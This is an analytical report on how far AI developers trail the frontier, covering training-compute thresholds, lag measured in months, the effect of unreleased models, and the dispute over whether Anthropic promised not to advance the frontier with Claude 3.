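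A rough calculation shows why the relative count stays flat. Suppose the largest model takes 16% of the year's training compute, near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale. The total is then about 6.3 times the largest run, and 90% of that is 5.6 times. If models in the top band average 40% of the size of the largest, 14 of them fit, whatever the absolute size of the largest run. The count does depend heavily on the largest run's share of compute. A 50% share gives four or five models, and a 5% share gives 45. The median is stable largely because of the assumption that this share and the division among size bands will stay within their past ranges.

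Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell inside the 90% intervals. This gives the method only limited support, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years and some intervals were very wide. For 2021, the median forecast was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest, but the actual number was 19.

Later counts fit the projections so far, but they are a weak test of them. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be. The 33 alone reach the bottom of the range projected for the end of that year. Epoch's estimates also put Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP, and those three models reach the bottom of the projected range for that threshold.

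The evidence for 2026 is thinner. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the median forecast of 32 more models for the year. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates that one training run, probably for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If this outside guess is right, at least one model has passed 10^27 FLOP, compared with a median forecast of two by the end of 2026.

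Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run instead of total compute. It projects about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, a little above Kumar and Manning's medians of 7 and 24. The agreement adds only a little confidence, since both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch database.

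The counts also depend on how a single model is defined. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that counted every substantially modified version as a separate model would get a higher number.

### What training compute leaves out

#### Better algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 4, 5 or 20 a year, depending on which generation of Meta's Llama models is the reference. The confidence intervals run from no gain to a factor of 50. At a factor of 5, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 2 × 10^25 in one year and 4 × 10^24 in two, which is below the EU's threshold.

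Small developers may benefit less than this suggests. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) indicate that most of the efficiency gains depend on scale, so labs with more compute have gained more from them. A lab that stays small may fall further behind than its compute alone would imply.

#### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Labs use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. The formula above covers only pretraining, so it omits the compute used in this stage. In *Thomson*, continued pretraining and the second stage of reinforcement learning together accounted for 85% of the largest model's compute.

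According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Part of the faster rise probably comes from the extra computing that reasoning models do when they answer, so the difference in rates doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

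#### Compute spent when answering

A model's training compute is fixed, but its performance depends on how long it works on a question, as GPT-6 Astra's wide spread of scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, and the true ratio surely varies by task. The supply of compute for running models is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

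#### Models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation is training a model on text written by a stronger model. It lets a small training run benefit from a much larger one, but no good estimate exists of how much compute it saves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dropped distilled models from its analysis of training compute because the stronger models' compute might distort the results. DataHub's copy of Epoch's dataset lists a separate column for the compute used to generate such training data.

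The formula gives some idea of the size of the problem. Suppose a teacher model with one trillion active parameters generates one trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. That takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth as much. If the teacher's own training took 10^26 FLOP, the student's training run was more than 500 times smaller.

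#### Undisclosed figures

Leading labs rarely publish their training compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release, even though training compute had been growing fivefold a year. Of the 33 models Epoch lists above 10^25 FLOP, nine have estimates marked as high-precision, and none of those are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Another eight have no figure, only a judgement that they must be above that threshold.

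When a lab has disclosed too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested the method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Two of the test models had used 6.3 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method put them at 2.0 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

If an outsider infers a model's compute from its scores, the figure isn't independent evidence of where the model stands or how well compute tracks capability.

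The Frontier Model Forum accepts that judging models by compute can miss small, dangerous ones and flag large, harmless ones. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends using compute at most as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. That seems right for a regulator, which can follow up with tests. But a lab's promise about compute doesn't include further tests unless the lab adds them.

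### What a promise to stay behind in compute would restrain

Suppose a lab promises never to train a model with more than half the compute of the largest run so far. If Grok 4 is the largest, the limit is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the guess about Mythos 5 is right, the limit is 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The lab would have to say whether it meant the largest known run or the largest that exists, though it could apply only the first definition.

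The promise would keep the lab from doing the largest training runs, and the lab would know before starting a run whether it would break the promise. If the biggest algorithmic gains depend on scale, the lab would also give up some of those. But the limit rises whenever a rival trains something larger. At the recent growth rate, a limit of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP would rise to 1.25 × 10^27 within a year. If every lab made the same promise and kept it, the largest run could never grow, but a single lab's promise would not slow the others.

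This promise also would not keep the lab behind in capability. GPT-5 used a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, so OpenAI could have made the promise before training it, kept it easily, and still released a model that scored higher than Grok 4 on the index.

A fixed limit would be stricter because it doesn't rise with rivals' spending. But the lab could still improve its algorithms, use more compute for each answer, and train its models on the outputs of stronger models. If the limit covered only pretraining, the lab could also expand reinforcement learning without restriction.

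*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes a more complete limit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, separately, post-training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and without the second limit they could keep improving those models. The treaty body would also monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP, partly to track improvements in algorithms and adjust the limits to match.

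According to *The Closing Window* (2026), any such limit works only if advanced models require large clusters of chips that somebody monitors, and if the models that developers can train below the limit are not dangerous. Monitoring is especially difficult under a voluntary promise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that even existing legal regimes have no independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. If outsiders had to infer compute from benchmark scores, their estimates would be off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they could not reliably tell whether a lab had stopped at half the compute of the largest training run or matched it.

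## Release dates, lag in months and unreleased models

Labs rarely publish their training compute, but their models' release dates are public, so a model's distance from the frontier can be stated as a lag in months. A model with a three-month lag performs about as well as the leading model did three months ago.

### How to calculate a lag

To calculate a lag, pick a level of performance, find the date the first model reached it, find the date the follower's model matched it, and subtract. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as:

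gap = D − T

An open-weight model's lag is D − T, where D is the date its developer released it and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the model scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, so the lag was 64 days.

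The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind.

A gap in points is the difference between two scores on the same day. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on Raschka's chosen index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368, a gap of 31. Points and months can move quite differently, because labs improve their public models in steps. Suppose a leading lab releases models that score 140 on 1 January, 150 on 1 May and 160 on 1 September, while a second lab follows:

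| Date | Event | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Follower releases a model scoring 140 | 10 | 5 months |
| 31 August | No release | 10 | 8 months |
| 1 September | Leader releases its 160 model | 20 | 8 months |
| 30 September | No release | 20 | 9 months |
| 1 October | Follower releases a model scoring 151 | 9 | 1 month |

The leader's launch in September doubles the gap in points but doesn't change the lag. The follower's launch in October cuts the lag from nine months to one. If the follower's new model had scored 149 instead of 151, the lag would have been five months, because the leader first passed 149 in May.

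The leader first reached a score of 150 five months ago but passed it only one month ago. Raschka and yaroslavvb would say that a model scoring exactly 150 today lags by five months. Epoch AI would say it lags by one month, because it counts from the last day the leader was not significantly better.

When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it was 3 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the gap widened to 6 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The release of GPT-5.5 did not change Kimi K2.6's lag in months.

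On 13 October, Google's lag fell from about seven months to about six weeks. Until then its latest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had 157 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a level OpenAI had reached in early March. That day, as Mantell and Stewart report, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, then six weeks old. The comparison is rough because Epoch refits its scores.

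A short lag doesn't mean that the follower is about to match today's leader. In June, yaroslavvb put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind because it matched GPT-5.4, but it was still nine points below Claude Fable 5, which had come out on 9 June. In Raschka's data, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5. If Kimi was the first open-weight model to do so, open-weight developers took 148 days to pass Fable 5, even though Kimi's own lag at release was 64 days.

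### Estimates of the open-weight lag

Raschka's estimate of three months is one of the shorter ones from 2026. When Anthropic filed to go public in October, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cited Epoch AI's estimate of a lag of about four months. The same month, Epoch put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

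Two other organisations published estimates over the summer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gives 4.4 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Lag | Period | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
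| Raschka | 93 days (64 at release) | 3 December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
| Epoch AI | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) | Average, January to May | ECI |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months | To September | Length of tasks models can complete |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months | July | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks |
| Barry | 6 to 7 months | October | Cybersecurity version of the ECI |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of end date. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). In mid-October those two models were about seven and six months old. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), so by Raschka's method its lag at release was only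 three to four months. That is still longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days, so open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

The four-month figure depends on how Epoch treats noise. Epoch recalculates its index many times using random resamples of the benchmark scores. If an open-weight model scores higher than a closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

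Kimi K2.6 shows the effect of the stricter rule. It scored 151.6 on the ECI, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least six months behind on 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch's analysis. But the 90% interval for its score ran up to 159, so Epoch couldn't rule out that it matched much newer models.

The average gap of 8 points also fits the longer estimate better. The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The four-month estimate is better read as close to the shortest lag consistent with the data. That estimate was also almost five months old when newspapers cited it in October.

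#### Which tests the estimate uses

AISI's estimate is a range because it used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models released four months before it. The second kind used simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks, and because a model with good enough hacking skills might still stall if it plans badly over a long attack.

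The measured lag is also longer when test questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This fits Epoch's suspicion that open-weight developers train for public tests, and it means that lag estimates based on those tests, including Epoch's own, are probably too low.

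The age of the tests affects the measured lag when the comparison goes back several years. yaroslavvb applied a 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index to every model and found that DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind. SemiAnalysis used benchmarks from each period instead and found that DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old.

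#### Turning task lengths into months

Mozilla used METR's time horizons and found that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones could. It also estimated that the closed models' time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. The lag follows from these two numbers:

lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. At that rate they would reach the closed models' current level in 3.9 × log₂(1.74), or about 3.1 months. So the lag can be 4.4 months looking back and 3.1 months looking forward. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up with the closed models in about 11 months.

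Such extrapolations have a poor record. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted an open-weight model at the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day. Estimates of the lag also differ in the direction of their trend. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven in 2026, while Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four.

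Mozilla's four-month lag also applies only to people who can run the largest models. A company that runs a model on one machine of its own is further behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla compared models running on providers' servers. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

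### Distances between labs and between countries

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on 30 November that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei's second estimate may be consistent with Raschka's, even though the best open-weight model is Chinese and was only three months behind. "Rarely more than" sets an upper limit, so a three-month lag fits. Amodei may also be counting models that US labs have not released, which would make their lead longer.

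Other estimates for China are mostly between the two. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* finds that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. It also quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who put the American lead at "six to nine months". These figures are not interchangeable with the open-weight lag, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American, including Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on 3 December.

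The uncertainty in estimates of lag is large compared with the lags that labs discuss. Microsoft, for example, plans to stay three to six months behind the frontier, and the choice of method alone can change an estimate from three months to six.

### The public and internal frontiers

All of these lags are counted from the date a model became public, or at least available to outsiders. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch likewise thinks its estimate is too low, because leading labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

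Followers have private models too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, and Raschka measures the lag to the day the weights came out. The public lag understates the real one only if leaders keep their models private for longer than followers do. If both keep them private for equally long, the two delays cancel out.

#### The staged release of Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos-class models reached different groups at different times. By Amodei's account, the models existed in February 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company wanted to give defenders a head start, according to its own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical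 software.

In June, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available. The White House had the company's flagship models shut down within days (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*). However, Mozilla's September report again lists Fable 5 among the deployed models.

Amodei says Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. OpenAI's releases support this, at least in cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 went on sale on 23 April, almost seven weeks before Fable 5, and scored 162 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. However, OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 in-house for some time before selling it. So Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's internal models was probably shorter than its lead over the models OpenAI was selling, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

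In April 2026, a comparison of generally released models would have placed Anthropic slightly behind its rivals, even though its partners were already using Mythos Preview, which was ahead at least in cybersecurity. Anthropic's best model on general release, Claude Opus 4.7, had an ECI of 156.2. Google had passed that score on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic was two months behind by this measure, although the difference in scores was well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 then passed both models with a score of 158.2.

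In May, AISI reported that the latest version of the withheld model, Mythos Preview, had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier version. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no other model had completed. Anthropic had thus improved the model considerably without releasing it to the public.

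The staged release also makes it hard to say how quickly others caught up. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If GLM-5.3 counts as having matched it in August, the lag is about six months from when Anthropic had Mythos Preview, four from the partner release and two from the general release. But GLM-5.3 was still five points behind on Epoch's broader cybersecurity index.

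Defenders' head start is best counted from April, when the first of them got access to Mythos. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already come close enough to make withholding Mythos irrelevant. That was premature, because the best open-weight model AISI had tested by July performed like closed models from November and February, well short of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, the head start lasted only about four months.

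#### Other unreleased models

Mathematics provides more evidence of strong unreleased models. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Epoch's data also include an AI Co-Mathematician from Google DeepMind, dated May 2026 and marked "unreleased". It has no ECI score, so it cannot affect the lags Epoch calculates from that index. These systems show that labs have mathematical abilities they don't sell, but nobody has published a comparison of the labs' unreleased models on the same problems, so it is unclear which lab leads internally.

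Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September, only 13 days before the public release. Measured to the partner release, Google was about four weeks behind Fable 5.1 instead of six. The delay may be much longer for Anthropic's next models, since the company paused general releases of new frontier models in November.

### Research with unreleased models

When a lab holds back a model from customers, its own researchers can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems.

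ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that, according to METR's review, Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR thought that AI help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration. A lab in that position could stop releasing models and still move its internal frontier faster than before.

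To slow research, a lab has to restrict its own use of the model. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting it work on future models, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule can apply whether or not the model is released. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the rule delays the benefit of the new model without stopping research.

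Holding back a model for a long time could slow research by reducing revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, and the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. If it had nothing new to sell for a year, it might have to cut its research budget. A hold of a few weeks would matter much less, and the chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead.

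Withholding a model may slow rivals more than it slows the lab that built it, because rivals can't train their own models on its outputs. But they can still catch up with the models already on sale, which shrinks the public lag. If the leading labs stopped releasing models altogether, an open-weight developer could eventually match the best public model and have a public lag of zero, however far the labs' unreleased models had advanced.

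## Anthropic's early statements about not pushing the frontier, and Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and published benchmark scores higher than GPT-4's. This surprised many people concerned with AI safety, who believed Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. Employees replied that the company had never made such a commitment. The evidence of what Anthropic had said comes partly from texts and interviews from before the launch, and partly from private conversations that the listeners described only after it.

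### Public statements and a pitch deck, 2022–2023

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and kept it in-house. *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's strategy essay of 8 March 2023, explains that the company decided to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". Anthropic wrote that it had since begun to release the model because the gap to "the public state of the art" was now smaller.

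Critics later relied on a sentence Anthropic had published about capabilities research, which it defined as work that makes AI systems better at any sort of task. The company generally didn't publish such work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)".

These sentences explain why Anthropic withheld research and delayed one model, but they set no limit on how capable its later models could be. The word "rate" refers to the whole field's pace, which a lab can increase without having the best model. Read literally, the remark about the gap even allows Anthropic to release a model that is still ahead of everyone else's, as long as the lead has shrunk.

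The essay also gives reasons for staying close to the leaders. Anthropic thought some safety methods could work only on large models, and that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. It wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also didn't want the most safety-conscious researchers to work only with systems "far behind the frontier".

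In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they met safety standards. The company was thus already using the word "commitment" for something specific that it had yet to make. The passage tied that commitment to safety standards and did not mention rivals' models.

Dario Amodei had been more direct in 2022, on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. He said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to build models "way bigger" than those of other organisations, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

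In a leaked 2023 pitch deck, however, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This is a forecast about the industry, but Anthropic had little reason to include it in a request for money unless it hoped to be one of those companies.

Later in 2023, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had been "relatively responsible" because it hadn't caused the acceleration in AI around the turn of that year. Once the acceleration had happened, he said, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that its essay had promised. The policy required stronger safeguards for stronger models, and its limits depended on how dangerous a model was, regardless of what other labs had released.

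### What Amodei told Moskovitz and Gwern

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote after the Claude 3 launch that he had understood from Amodei that Anthropic had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His post later disappeared, but the phrase is quoted elsewhere, including in the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post that defends the release. It is unclear when Moskovitz and Amodei spoke. A conversation before ChatGPT's release would be easier to reconcile with a later change of plan than one in early 2024.

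Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then gave a more detailed account, describing a conversation with Amodei from late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. According to Gwern, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but it would release access only to "second-best models". It would wait for another lab to raise the standard before catching up, to avoid feeding a race without falling so far behind that it became irrelevant.

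Gwern thought Anthropic's first releases matched this policy. For a long time, Claude 2 could take in much longer texts than any other decent model, but it was substantially weaker than GPT-4. Gwern evidently didn't count its lead in text length as a breach. Gwern also recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board over a paper she co-wrote, which mentioned in passing that Anthropic was not pushing the frontier as OpenAI was. If Gwern remembered correctly, the belief had spread well beyond Amodei's personal contacts before Claude 3.

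The two accounts support each other, but they aren't fully independent. Gwern was writing more than a year after the conversation and had already seen Moskovitz's version, which could have influenced Gwern's memory. But Moskovitz's phrase doesn't mention second-best models or waiting for other labs, so Gwern can't have taken those details from it.

The table shows how far each statement settles the four things that a reader needs in order to check it.

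| Statement | Type of record | Measure | Models compared | Distance | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on a podcast, 2022 | Recorded interview | Size | Other organisations' models | Not "way bigger", "reasonably close" | View of what Anthropic should do |
| Gwern on a talk in October 2022 | Recollection from 2024 | None given | Released models | Second best | Policy |
| Essay of March 2023, on research | Published text | Rate of progress | The whole field | None given | Wish |
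| Essay of March 2023, on releasing Claude | Published text | None given | Public models | A "smaller" gap | Explanation of a past decision |
| Pitch deck, 2023 | Leaked document | None given | All competitors | Too far ahead to catch | Forecast |
| Amodei to Patel, 2023 | Recorded interview | None given | None given | "On the frontier" | Description |
| Moskovitz on a talk of unknown date | Recollection from 2024 | None given | Launched models | Not "meaningfully" ahead | Commitment |

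Only the two private accounts describe anything that sounds like a rule about future releases. Gwern's version would have kept Anthropic behind its rivals, while Moskovitz's wording would have let it match them or even lead by a little.

### The Claude 3 launch

Anthropic announced three models on 4 March 2024, named Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in ascending order of capability. AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), a reprint of the announcement, claims that the family "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Anthropic also described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and promised frequent updates over the following months. It hypothesized that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes, an argument it has since developed at length.

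The scores are in the model card, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). It gives GPT-4 results for 12 academic benchmarks, and Opus was ahead on all of them, with one small exception. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, GPT-4 was slightly ahead when the models saw no worked examples first. A selection:

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.9% | 67.0% |
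| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 90.7% | 74.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 35.7% |
| MATH (mathematical problems) | 61% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge and reasoning) | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 161 | 163 |
| GRE, quantitative | 159 | 163 |

The results are mixed when exams written for humans are included. Opus did better on the bar exam's multiple-choice section, but GPT-4 did better on the LSAT and on two of the three parts of the GRE. On MMLU, HellaSwag and one other benchmark, Opus led by less than half a point. The test conditions also differed. On MGSM, for example, GPT-4 was given eight worked examples and Opus none, which if anything should have favoured GPT-4.

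In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, Willison (2024) called the scores "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release.

But most of these comparisons used the original GPT-4, from March 2023. By the launch, OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for it. The footnote is attached to the GPT-4 results on HumanEval and MATH, two of the four benchmarks on which Opus had its largest leads. The footnote was easy to miss. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* reported that Opus had narrowly beaten GPT-4 Turbo, but the MMLU score it quoted for GPT-4 Turbo, 86.4%, was the original GPT-4's.

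Readers who looked up the newer results concluded that Claude 3 had barely moved the frontier, if at all. One of them compiled the published scores and found that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark with results for both. GPQA was not among them, but Opus led the older GPT-4 by so much on that benchmark that the same reader expected Opus to beat every version of GPT-4. On a new test of 267 word-grouping puzzles from the *New York Times*, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3.

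GPT-4 Turbo's higher scores may come partly from better prompts, since Anthropic pointed out that engineers had tuned the prompts and worked examples used to get them. Some people found Opus better in use than its scores suggested. One reader, who had written that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, used it for a day in place of GPT-4. It seemed noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning, and the reader now thought it had advanced the frontier "at least a little".

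Around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, someone reported that Anthropic had told them it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at launch. The report describes a conversation and does not give the company's exact words. If the report is accurate, Anthropic could not easily defend the launch by saying that Claude 3 was only catching up.

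### The case that Anthropic broke a commitment

Moskovitz used the word "commitment" to describe what the chief executive had told him. One critic in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call* said that Anthropic had assured many people, in roughly the same words, that it would not meaningfully advance the frontier. The critic thought the announcement alone broke that assurance, whatever the model could really do. Outsiders can enforce such a commitment only if they object no later than when the company publicly claims to have done what it said it wouldn't.

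Another participant was willing to treat the announcement as ordinary marketing, which is exaggerated at every company and may not reflect what the technical staff believe. The critic replied that people can't hold an organisation to account if they ignore its public statements, and added that Anthropic had kept running advertisements calling Claude 3 the smartest model on the market.

The critic's argument is stronger. The point of not advancing the frontier was to avoid provoking a race, and rivals react to what a company claims as well as to what independent tests later show. A lab that announces it has taken the lead puts pressure on OpenAI even if the lead is small. Commentators disagreed about how much pressure Claude 3 added. Some thought OpenAI now had to hurry out its next model, while others doubted that the launch would change its schedule.

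The commitment is difficult to apply because Moskovitz's phrase includes no measure and no threshold for "meaningfully". Anthropic kept its word if the measure is the set of benchmarks on which GPT-4 Turbo was also tested. If each benchmark counts separately, Anthropic probably broke the commitment on GPQA, where its score was nearly 15 points above the best published GPT-4 result. Anthropic averaged ten runs on that test because single runs varied so much, so the lead is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

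The result is similarly mixed under Gwern's version, since Opus was second best on the shared benchmarks and probably the best on GPQA. Both private accounts are about what Anthropic would launch or release, and a model that OpenAI kept in-house could not have raised the standard for customers. This weakens the argument, made by some defenders of the launch, that matching a year-old GPT-4 was compatible with staying behind because OpenAI had surely built something stronger since.

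Neither account gives an end date or an exception, so it is impossible to tell whether a commitment from October 2022 was still supposed to hold after ChatGPT set off the race that the commitment was meant to prevent.

### The case that there was only a general strategy

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the fullest defence in the same discussion. He said he had talked regularly with the company's senior staff before joining and had never heard any of them promise to stay behind. He could remember only one mention of the idea, a rumour that had already passed between two people outside Anthropic. Employees did talk about thinking carefully about when to release models and about advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work, but he said it was always clear to him that these were "just general thoughts about strategy".

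Hubinger attributed the confusion to an honest miscommunication and to claims changing as people repeated them. Another participant disagreed, citing a second Anthropic employee who had said the idea was widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined. Hubinger read this employee's words privately and thought the participant had misdescribed them. The quotation has not been published, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

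Early public remarks fit Hubinger's description fairly well. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another employee, had said that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". A company can hold that aim and still release a strong model that it thinks will do more good than harm.

Distortion through retelling could explain why so many people in AI safety shared the belief, but it doesn't explain the two most important accounts, because Moskovitz and Gwern each heard about the policy from Amodei himself. If the general-strategy reading is right, both must have mistaken a plan for a firmer commitment. That is quite possible, since people often remember "we don't intend to" as "we won't". It is less likely for Gwern, who recalled a fairly elaborate policy with a rule for when Anthropic would catch up.

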